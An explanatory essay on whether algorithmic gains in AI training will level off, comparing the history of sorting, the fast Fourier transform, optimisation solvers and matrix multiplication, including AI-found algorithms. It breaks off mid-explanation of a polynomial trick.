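# Do Algorithmic Gains in AI Level Off? New Methods Compared with Sorting and the Fast Fourier Transform

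## What does it mean for algorithmic gains to level off?

AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find methods that get the same result with less. Such a saving is called an algorithmic gain and is usually stated as a factor, so a 2x gain halves the computation. AI systems now do a growing share of the work to find more of these gains, which makes it more pressing to know whether the gains will run out.

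Older parts of computer science give some reason to think algorithmic gains in AI will level off. For more than sixty years, people have been refining ways to sort a list and to compute the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its component frequencies. New versions of either rarely save much now. The methods that train language models, the systems behind chatbots, are far younger, and they look wasteful compared with a human learner.

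*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that gains from better AI algorithms will level off as they did in sorting. The big gains in sorting came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort (2002) added only a little. Readers replied that AI systems use data far less efficiently than people do, so better learning algorithms must be possible. The author conceded that the point about algorithms was the weakest part of the case.

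This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "level off" means. The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### Counting the work

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. It determines "which calculations computers use to solve problems" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*). Two algorithms can give identical answers but require vastly different amounts of computation.

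Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. For a list of n items, it can need about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half the same way and merges the results, which takes about n log₂ n comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is about 500,000 comparisons against 10,000, a 50x gain. For a million items, the gain is about 25,000x. The gain grows with the size of the list because the two algorithms differ in growth rate, meaning how fast the work increases as the problem gets bigger.

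A constant factor is the multiplier in front of the growth rate, such as the 5 in 5n log n. Cutting that 5 to 2.5 gives a 2x gain on lists of any length. Gains from constant factors can be very large. A programmer in the forum thread *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* used Python to multiply two matrices (square tables of numbers), each 1,000 by 1,000. Plain nested loops took 130 to 140 seconds. The numpy library took about 40 milliseconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster. The programmer attributed the difference largely to compiled code and better use of the cache, the small fast memory beside the processor.

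AI researchers count arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions. Each of the million entries in that matrix product takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, so the whole product takes about two billion FLOP. The loops and the library do roughly the same arithmetic, so someone who counts only FLOP would miss the library's enormous speed-up.

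A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a given number of steps. For example, to find the largest of n numbers by comparing them, a method has to rule out the other n − 1. Each comparison rules out at most one number, so any such method needs at least n − 1 comparisons. Going through the list once and remembering the largest number so far takes exactly n − 1, so no other comparison-based method can improve on it. Sorting by comparisons also has a lower bound, and the best methods come close to it, but nobody has a comparable proof for training a language model.

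### Measuring a gain in AI training

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats training compute as proportional to the number of parameters active in each step multiplied by the number of training steps. A run with twice the active parameters and three times the steps therefore uses six times as much compute.

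The harder part is deciding what "the same result" means. Everyone agrees on when a list is in order, whereas a model can be better or worse by degrees. Hernandez and Brown, in a 2020 analysis for OpenAI, dealt with this by holding performance constant. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and asked how much compute later designs needed to match it. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 0.71 teraflop/s-days where AlexNet had needed 3.1, a gain of a little over 4x. (A teraflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a trillion FLOP per second for a day.)

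The usual measure for language models is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of one in four, its loss on that word is 2 bits. At one in two the loss is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. The model's score is its average loss over a long text, and lower is better. Some sources report perplexity, which is the same information on another scale. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words.

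Pretraining loss scores can be compared only when they are measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures that all come from one fixed set of the company's own code, which OpenAI kept out of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. This is a major limitation, because a gain in that stage would leave the loss unchanged.

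Once researchers have a measure of performance, they can compute a new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Researchers train a model as efficiently as the old method allows, using compute C, and record its performance. They then add the new technique, keep C the same, and record the better performance. Finally, they estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach that better performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. This gain applies only to the test used, since a model that learns to use a calculator may improve several-fold at arithmetic without improving at anything else.

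The size of a gain can also depend on training compute, in which case the gain is scale-dependent. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate two comparisons: how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, and how much less the new method needs to match the old. Suppose a new method matches an old run of 10²² FLOP with half the compute, while the old method would need 3 × 10²² FLOP to match a new run of 10²² FLOP. The gain "at 10²² FLOP" is then 2x or 3x, depending on the direction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) handles this by writing the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

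Effective compute combines the two sources of progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a 5x gain counts as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both better algorithms and better training data raise this figure, which is why Ho thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a slight misnomer.

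### Three meanings of "level off"

Someone who says that gains are levelling off may mean any of these:

- **Ceiling:** the method already does nearly as well as any method could.
- **Rising cost:** each further doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.
- **Slowing pace:** efficiency grows by a smaller factor this year than it did last year.

They often occur together, and a field that reaches its ceiling always stops improving. Before then, each can occur alone.

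A steady record of gains is poor evidence that a method is far from its limit. If ten researchers double a method's efficiency every year, starting from 25% of the best attainable efficiency, it reaches 50% after one year and 100% after two. No further gain is then possible, even though the number of researchers and the pace of improvement stayed the same until then.

Now suppose efficiency can still improve a million-fold before reaching its ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before: ten researcher-years, then twenty, then forty. If the field also doubles its staff every year, efficiency still doubles every year. Much of industry roughly follows this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

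Progress could also slow because half the staff left. Each doubling would still take ten researcher-years and the limit would be as far away as before, but five people would need two years to do what ten did in one. The cause of a real slowdown can be just as hard to identify. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, computer scientists in the 1970s improved 30% of the algorithm families then known (a family is the set of algorithms that solve one problem), and the rate fell in later decades. The draft suggests diminishing returns as one possible cause but says the actual cause is unclear.

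Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Software gains must eventually plateau, but diminishing returns or regulation could slow them long before that.

### The arithmetic of headroom

Headroom is a method's best attainable efficiency divided by its current efficiency. A method at 1% of its best attainable efficiency can still improve 100x, one at 50% can improve 2x, and one at 90% can improve only about 1.1x, however talented the people working on it are.

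Some parts of an AI system can improve much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, while other algorithms in the system may still improve by large factors. When the total compute is the sum of what two parts use, the part that does not improve soon accounts for most of it. Suppose a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes, and researchers cut the compute one of them needs by a factor of 100. The run still needs 50.5% of its original compute, an overall gain of just under 2x.

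AI assistance changes how fast a field uses up its headroom. At one doubling a year, a 100x headroom lasts a little under seven years. If AI doubles the speed of the search, the headroom lasts a little over three years, and the total gain is still 100x. AI may well find methods no human would have thought of, but those methods were always possible, so a correct figure for the ceiling would already include them. AI can, however, change people's estimate of the ceiling. For AI training, that estimate is very uncertain because there is no lower bound to measure against.

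### The feedback loop

Unlike sorting algorithms, AI models can help with the research that improves them, which is an important difference between the two fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "core feedback loop" in which better algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and those models then help to find better algorithms.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the amount of research needed for each further gain. Suppose each doubling of efficiency yields models that double the total research effort. If the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, it arrives sooner, and the one after that sooner still. If it needs exactly twice as much, the pace stays constant. If it needs more, the pace keeps falling, even though AI is doing more research than ever. So progress can accelerate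 even when each gain takes more research than the last, but having AI do all the research would not guarantee acceleration.

Each pass through the loop also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay before an improvement increases research capability separately from the strength of the loop. That strength can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at, until those parts approach their limits or the neglected parts make up most of the cost. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, describes the dynamics as poorly understood. It says that self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly, or that the resources needed to sustain it could grow explosively.

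Forecasts of AI depend heavily on which of these happens. If algorithmic gains run out soon, further progress has to come mostly from other inputs, such as more chips, which require factories and electricity. If large gains remain and AI can find them easily, capabilities could improve quickly on the hardware that companies already own. Ho adds that when the compute needed for a given capability falls fast and the methods are easy to copy, other developers can match a leading company's model soon after it appears.

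## Why have sorting and the fast Fourier transform stopped getting much faster?

Sorting and the fast Fourier transform are the usual examples of algorithms whose gains ran out. Comparison sorting has come within a few percent of a limit that can be derived in a few lines. The Fourier transform also seemed to have reached its limit, but nobody could prove it, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the transform can be computed faster than the supposed limit. The proof changes the theory a great deal but has so far had almost no effect on the software people use.

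### The limit on comparison sorting

A comparison sort orders a list using only comparisons between two items to see which should come first. If the n items are all different, they can arrive in n! (n factorial) orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three items have 6 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million. Each order needs a different rearrangement, so the comparisons have to identify which order the list is in.

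A comparison has two possible answers, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders. After k comparisons, the worst case still leaves at least n!/2ᵏ orders, and the method cannot finish until only one is left. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!). For three items, log₂ 6 is about 2.6, so some lists need three comparisons. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) reaches the same bound from the fact that a random order contains log₂(n!) bits of information and one comparison reveals at most one bit.

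Every comparison sort needs at least 8,530 comparisons on some lists of 1,000 items, because log₂(1000!) is about 8,529.4. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no future comparison sort can improve on its worst case by more than about 5%. (The figure of 10,000 given earlier came from the rougher estimate n log₂ n.)

Researchers closed most of this gap long ago. The 1959 Ford–Johnson algorithm sorts 1,000 items in at most 8,641 comparisons, according to a formula in *Sorting Algorithms with Restrictions* (Aslanyan, 2011). That is 1.3% above the bound. *QuickXsort* (2013) describes a method that averages about n log₂ n − 1.399n comparisons on long lists of n items. The bound is about n log₂ n − 1.443n, so the method exceeds it by less than one comparison for every twenty items.

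The remaining questions are small. *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting* (2017) reported that nobody knew whether sorting 16 items takes 45 or 46 comparisons. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) showed that it takes 46.

### How the fast Fourier transform works

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as the air pressure at n moments in a recording, and returns n numbers, one for each frequency. To get the number for one frequency, you multiply each sample by the value of a wave of that frequency at the same moment, then add up the products. The products reinforce each other if the recording contains that frequency and cancel out if it doesn't.

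In symbols, the output for frequency j is

X(j) = x₀ + ωʲx₁ + ω²ʲx₂ + … + ω⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʲxₙ₋₁

where ω is a complex number that represents 1/n of a full turn around a circle. There are n outputs and each one uses all n samples, so working directly from this definition takes about n² multiplications.

The fast version avoids most of this work by splitting the problem in half. It takes the even-numbered samples and the odd-numbered samples and transforms each set separately. If E(j) and O(j) are the two results, then:

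- X(j) = E(j) + ωʲO(j)
- X(j + n/2) = E(j) − ωʲO(j)

The same two numbers, E(j) and O(j), give two outputs, because half a turn around the circle only changes the sign of ωʲ. A transform of length n therefore requires two transforms of length n/2, plus work proportional to n. The method splits each half again until it reaches single samples, after log₂ n rounds. Each round takes about n steps, so the total is about n log₂ n.

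For 1,048,576 samples (2²⁰), computing a Fourier transform directly takes about 1.1 trillion steps (n²), while the fast Fourier transform takes about 21 million (n log₂ n), roughly 52,000 times fewer. James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast method in 1965. *On the Fast Fourier Transform on SU(2)* (2026) traces it to the Cold War, when scientists wanted to pick out underground nuclear explosions from seismic recordings.

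### Four decades for a quarter

After that jump, all the published improvements for the next six decades reduced only the constant factor. Researchers measured these improvements by counting every addition and multiplication of real numbers for lengths that are powers of two. The Cooley–Tukey method takes about 5n log₂ n of these operations. In 1968, R. Yavne reduced the leading constant to 4 with a method now called split-radix, which splits the problem into one half and two quarters.

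Yavne's exact count was 4n log₂ n − 6n + 8. According to Haynal and Haynal's *Generating and Searching Families of FFT Algorithms* (2011), it held the record for 35 years, and many people believed it was the best possible. Then James Van Buskirk, later working with Thomas Lundy, beat it. The new method rescales the multipliers (the powers of ω in the formulas above) so that some multiplications become unnecessary. Johnson and Frigo's *A modified split-radix FFT with reduced arithmetic complexity* (2007) gave a simple recursive version that needs about 6% fewer operations than Yavne's. Haynal and Haynal then turned the search into a logic puzzle for a computer, which found methods that need fewer operations than split-radix even with the ordinary multipliers.

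Alman and Rao set the current record for the constant in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*. They reached 15/4, less than 1% below Johnson and Frigo's figure.

| Year | Method | Leading term | Operations for 1,048,576 samples (leading term only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Cooley and Tukey | 5n log₂ n | 104.9 million |
| 1968 | Yavne | 4n log₂ n | 83.9 million |
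| 2007 | Johnson and Frigo | (34/9)n log₂ n | 79.2 million |
| 2022 | Alman and Rao | (15/4)n log₂ n | 78.6 million |

In the four decades after Cooley and Tukey, further work reduced the fast Fourier transform's constant factor by about a quarter, with most of that reduction coming in the first three years.

### What mathematicians could prove about the transform

This record looks a lot like the one for sorting, but the proofs that the transform needs n log n steps all depend on assumptions about how the calculation works.

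Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof tracks volume and assumes that the multipliers stay below a fixed size. The transform turns n numbers into n other numbers and stretches volumes by a factor of nⁿᐟ². If each step adds two earlier values, each multiplied by a number no larger than 1, it can at most double the largest volume reached so far. So the calculation needs at least log₂(nⁿᐟ²) = (n/2) log₂ n steps.

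Ailon (2014), in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, pointed out a weakness in this result. Dividing every output by √n gives an equally useful transform that doesn't stretch volume at all, and Morgenstern's argument doesn't show that this version is hard to compute. Ailon proved a lower bound proportional to (n log n)/R for any scaling of the transform, where R measures how unevenly the calculation stretches its inputs along the way. The bound weakens as R grows, which leaves room for a faster method, but a large R can also let small rounding errors grow into large ones. Ailon (2016), in *Paraunitary Matrices, Entropy, Algebraic Condition Number and Fourier Computation*, tightened this trade-off by showing that the speed-up can grow no faster than the square root of a related measure.

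For algorithms without restrictions, mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 40 years to prove that the number of operations the transform needs must grow even slightly faster than n. Sorting had a proven lower bound for every method that works by comparisons, but the transform's long lack of progress had only partial explanations.

### The autumn of 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI released a method that computes the Fourier transform in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscript and the many others that complexity theorist Lance Fortnow catalogued in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the result amazing, because n log n had seemed to be the best possible, but "of absolutely no practical value, for now", and wondered whether the improvement would grow.

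Within weeks, online contributors had raised the saving in the exponent from 10⁻¹³ to about 0.003. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, raised it to 0.0030201659, an improvement of 0.0000000059 over the earlier certified figure, and proved the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. They also showed that the circuit they had inherited fails the necessary test at 0.003020166, so this line of work had almost no room for further improvement. Even if the method had no overhead, a saving of 0.003 in the exponent would reduce the computation for a transform of a million samples by less than 1%.

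Then on November 24 OpenAI released a different method that brought the exponent of the logarithm arbitrarily close to one half. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the result in the standard model, which counts steps that each form a weighted sum of two earlier values. The transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) steps, and for any ε > 0 there is a method that needs at most a constant times n(log n)^(1/2+ε). The lower bound holds for multipliers of any size, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1970s. The proofs of both bounds have been checked in Lean.

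The faster method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that only adds and subtracts its inputs. It processes many inputs together, with their signs shifted in a coordinated way. A polynomial then gives the correct result at almost every position, and the method corrects the rest. The method is faster because the polynomial's degree grows only like the square root of the number of sign-changing operations.

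Morgenstern's and Ailon's theorems still hold, so the new method has to fall outside their assumptions. To beat n log n on the standard transform, for example, it has to use multipliers that grow with n.

Multiplying very large whole numbers has a similar history, since the fast methods rely on Fourier transforms. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says people widely believed n log n was optimal for this problem too. Harvey helped find the n log n method and thinks the new result is a huge advance, even though it initially reduced the exponent of log n by only 2⁻¹⁸². As n grows, a saving of any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually exceeds the improvements mathematicians had made since 1971.

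None of this is likely to speed up a phone or an MRI scanner soon. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and the square root of that is about 4.5, so Maier puts the possible saving at a factor of four or five at most, before constant factors. Those constants could easily cancel that saving. OpenAI's paper doesn't give them, and its step count leaves out memory access and data movement, which take up most of the time in real programs. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to be useful at any practical size.

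The episode shows that a long stall is weak evidence of a limit. People thought Yavne's count was the best possible, and later thought the same of n log n. They were wrong both times, whereas for sorting they had a proof of the limit.

### Gains from changing the problem

A lower bound applies only to the problem and the kind of method it describes. Programmers have made some very large gains by using information that the general problem leaves out.

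To sort 1,000 exam marks, each a whole number from 0 to 100, you can set up 101 counters, count how many times each mark occurs, and then write the marks out in order. This method, called counting sort, takes roughly 1,100 steps and no comparisons, so the limit of 8,530 comparisons doesn't apply. *DialSort* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to n + U, where n is the number of items and U is the number of possible values. That is the best possible when U is no larger than about n. With 64-bit numbers, U is about 18 billion billion, which makes counting sort impractical. Other methods can sort such numbers in time proportional to n log log U, and log₂ log₂ U is then only 6.

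Integer sorting is less settled than comparison sorting. The main open problem, described in *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (2026), is whether a computer can always sort n integers in time proportional to n. Researchers can do this when the machine's words are short (about log n bits) or very long (at least about log² n × log log n bits), but not for every size in between. For lists too big for a computer's memory, where moving blocks of data to and from disk takes most of the time, *Undirected Multiple-Unicast Network Coding and Faster External-Memory Integer Sorting* (October 2026) beats the comparison bound by a small power of a logarithm. When the memory holds only two blocks, this is the logarithm of the block size.

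Integer sorting also has limits, and AI has started to find them. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication included a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the bound grows as n times a power of log n, for circuits built from simple logic gates. Sorting puts any duplicates side by side, where a circuit can find them with little extra work, so the bound also applies to sorting. A circuit's size is measured in operations on single bits, while counting sort's running time is measured in operations on whole numbers, so the bound doesn't contradict counting sort. Nobody has yet worked out a value for the power, so the bound can't be used to tell how close today's methods are to the limit.

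The Fourier transform also has an easier version for signals in which only a few frequencies matter and the rest are close to zero, as is the case for many real signals. Any exact method for n samples has to produce n outputs, so it needs at least about n steps. In 2012, a group at MIT published a sparse Fourier transform that finds only the important frequencies. If a signal contains exactly k frequencies, the number of steps is proportional to k log n. With 100 frequencies in 1,048,576 samples, k log₂ n is 2,000, while n log₂ n for the full transform is about 21 million. That would be a gain of about 10,000x before constant factors. The gain disappears if the signal contains most frequencies.

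Even comparison sorting takes less work when the list has some structure. Aslanyan notes that checking a list that is already in order takes only n − 1 comparisons. Timsort, the 2002 method mentioned earlier, takes advantage of the sorted stretches that are common in real data.

Programmers can also save time by fitting the code to the machine without changing the mathematics. *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (2026), which Johnson and Frigo first published as a book chapter in 2008, explains why the fastest Fourier software looks so different from the textbook version. Their library, FFTW, arranges the work to suit the processor's layers of memory and its registers, the few slots that hold the numbers in use. The method with the fewest operations isn't always the fastest. The experiments in *QuickXsort* included variants that use slightly more comparisons than necessary because they run faster.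 The shorter machine code that the AI system AlphaDev found for sorting very short lists is also a gain of this kind.

### Why levelling off was likely

Sorting and the fast Fourier transform have stopped getting much faster largely because the first big improvement in each left little to gain. After 1965, a transform of a million samples took about 100 arithmetic operations per sample (5 × 20). An exact method has to use every sample, so it could never take much less than one operation per sample. Anyone could therefore have known in 1965 that, after a gain of 52,000x, any further speedup at that size would be roughly 100x at most. Sorting had even less room to improve once merge sort was within 5% of the limit for 1,000 items.

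Progress has also slowed partly because both problems are fixed and exact. A researcher who chooses a better goal or accepts a nearly right answer is solving a different problem. The sparse transform gained so much because it solves a different problem.

An algorithm can stop improving without a proved bound, as the fast Fourier transform did for decades. A proof shows how much improvement is still possible. For comparison sorts, it showed that little was possible, but for the transform people had only the record of past attempts, as they do for AI training today. Someone looking at that record in 2025 would have seen that the constant factor had fallen by a quarter in sixty years, and could reasonably have concluded that no algorithm would beat n log n.

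## Do old algorithms ever start improving again?

Some old algorithms do start improving again, but many never improve. The Fourier transform went sixty-one years without a better growth rate, then got several within two months. Other famous problems also saw progress that autumn, including matrix multiplication, where there had been little since 1990. Yet for about half of the problems in computer science textbooks, algorithms have barely improved since the first solution. The steadiest gains have come in software for planning and logic problems, where many small techniques add up.

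### A count of textbook algorithms

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people pick them for having improved a lot or for having stopped improving. Sherry and Thompson instead searched 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers and found 113 algorithm families that a textbook author had considered important. Comparison sorting is one of these families, with 18 algorithms.

A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst case had a better growth rate, such as n log n instead of n². By that standard, the 113 families contained 276 algorithms, an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the original.

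Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on very large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These were mostly problems whose first solution took exponential time, which means each extra item multiplies the work. If the work doubles with each item, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps, more than any computer could finish, whereas a later method that takes n³ steps for n items needs a million.

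The results depend heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The yearly rates average over a family's whole history, so they make progress look much smoother than it was. A single 1,000x gain followed by sixty years without improvement averages about 12% a year, which is close to the median for a million items. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges records so that the most common lookups are quick. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n, a growth rate that no exact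 method has improved on since.

The 1970s were the best decade for such jumps. Researchers created 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates later fell. Besides diminishing returns, Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been optimal, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods. Researchers could also have moved because exact methods had stopped improving. Of the three explanations, only optimality implies a limit to improvement.

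The survey covers only exact algorithms, which excludes anything like training a language model. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't count the reduction in the Fourier transform's constant from 5 to 15/4 as progress. Sherry and Thompson did check whether algorithms with better growth rates had larger constants. They could reconstruct the step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and including the constants made almost no difference to the size of the improvement. They name matrix multiplication as a likely exception.

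### Solvers that kept getting faster

A linear program is a problem of finding the best mix of quantities when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A bakery might use one to work out how many loaves and cakes to make with its flour and oven time to earn the most. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route, which usually makes the problem much harder. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of logical conditions. Companies use programs called solvers on all three kinds of problem, to schedule staff or check chip designs.

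Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from around 2001 with those from two decades later. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. On top of that, better algorithms had made solving linear programs about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. These algorithmic gains average roughly 12% and 22% a year. They understate the progress, because the new solvers can finish in seconds some problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

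In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) made a similar comparison by running twenty-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. The better algorithms mattered at least as much as the better hardware.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. (A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57%.) Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in both games. Across the six domains, the gains from algorithms were usually 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

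These figures probably make progress look faster than it usually is, since people tend to write about the problems that improved. In SAT competitions, where organisers collect results as they happen, solvers improved by 5–15% a year. Surveys that chose their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Grace reports that some mixed-integer solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year, but warns that people had noticed mixed-integer programming because it was improving rapidly. Doubling every year for twenty years would give a million-fold gain, compared with the 50x that Koch and colleagues measured. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and test problems, but the lower one is the safer guide.

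Grace points out that progress can be slowing by one measure and accelerating by another. By 2013, a year after AlexNet, machine learning had shown steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy for decades, with some recent improvement in vision. Anyone who took those figures as a sign of a ceiling would have been badly wrong about the next decade. Percentages are misleading near the top of the scale, because going from 98% to 99% accuracy adds one point but halves the errors.

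Solvers probably kept improving because they have many parts to improve. A mixed-integer solver has steps for simplifying the problem, ruling out regions that cannot contain the answer, guessing good solutions and choosing what to try next, and its developers can work on each one. Real problems also have structure that a worst-case analysis ignores. Huiberts, who studies optimisation, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real-world solvers are full of "special tricks and dark floating-point magic". AI training also has many interacting parts, so it resembles these solvers much more than it resembles sorting.

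### Small savings in old code

AI systems first improved old algorithms by finding better constant factors. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaDev, which writes a sorting routine one machine instruction at a time. It earns a reward if the routine sorts correctly and runs quickly. AlphaDev's routine for lists of exactly three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human version, and its routine for five items has 42, compared with 46.

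The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. A library sorts a long list by breaking it into small pieces and uses these routines only at the end, so they take up little of the total time. AlphaDev did not change the bound on comparisons, because it removed other kinds of instructions.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can work on whole programs. Language models propose changes to the code, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It made a matrix kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Those two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

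AlphaEvolve also improved on a record from 1969. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49. A 2% saving after 56 years looked like a sign that matrix multiplication had little room left for improvement.

### How matrix multiplication got stuck

The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the product. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, but it needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so you can split two large matrices into four blocks each, multiply them with 7 block products, and compute each of those products the same way.

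The saving grows with each halving. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can be halved ten times, so the ordinary method needs 8¹⁰ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion, while Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. In general, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

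This table shows how the best proven exponent fell. The step counts are for multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns each, and they use only the power of n, without constant factors.

| Date | Exponent | Steps (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 70,000 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 179 |
| Early 2026 | 2.3712 | 169 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 |

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published the 1990 method. Over the next 36 years, many researchers refined it and reduced the step count at this size by about 6%. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall showed that a wide class of variations on the Coppersmith–Winograd approach could not get the exponent below 2.3078. Their result left open whether a different approach could do better.

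### The jump to 9/4

OpenAI's model found a different approach. Its first result, in late September 2026, brought the exponent below 2.258, and its second, on October 2, brought it to 9/4, or 2.25. For million-by-million matrices, that cuts the step count by a factor of about 5.3 from the record before these two results. The original proof showed that faster methods must exist but did not construct them. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the 13-page argument gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive.

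Within a month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the idea into an explicit algorithm. Like Strassen's, it repeatedly applies a fixed recipe that saves some block products. The recipe comes from a trick for multiplying polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 5z + 2z².

Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Instead of multiplying A by each one, you multiply it by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, for c differences in all. You then shift the results and add them up:

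(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … + (zᶜ⁻¹APᶜ − zᶜAPᶜ⁺¹) = AP₁ − zᶜAPᶜ⁺¹

All the middle terms cancel. If the chain is long enough, AP₁ ends before the last term begins, so you can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the other products one by one. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications. It doesn't save any work yet, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the cancellation leaves a gap between the two remaining terms, and an extra product fits into it. The c multiplications then give c + 2 results, one of which is only the middle part of a product.

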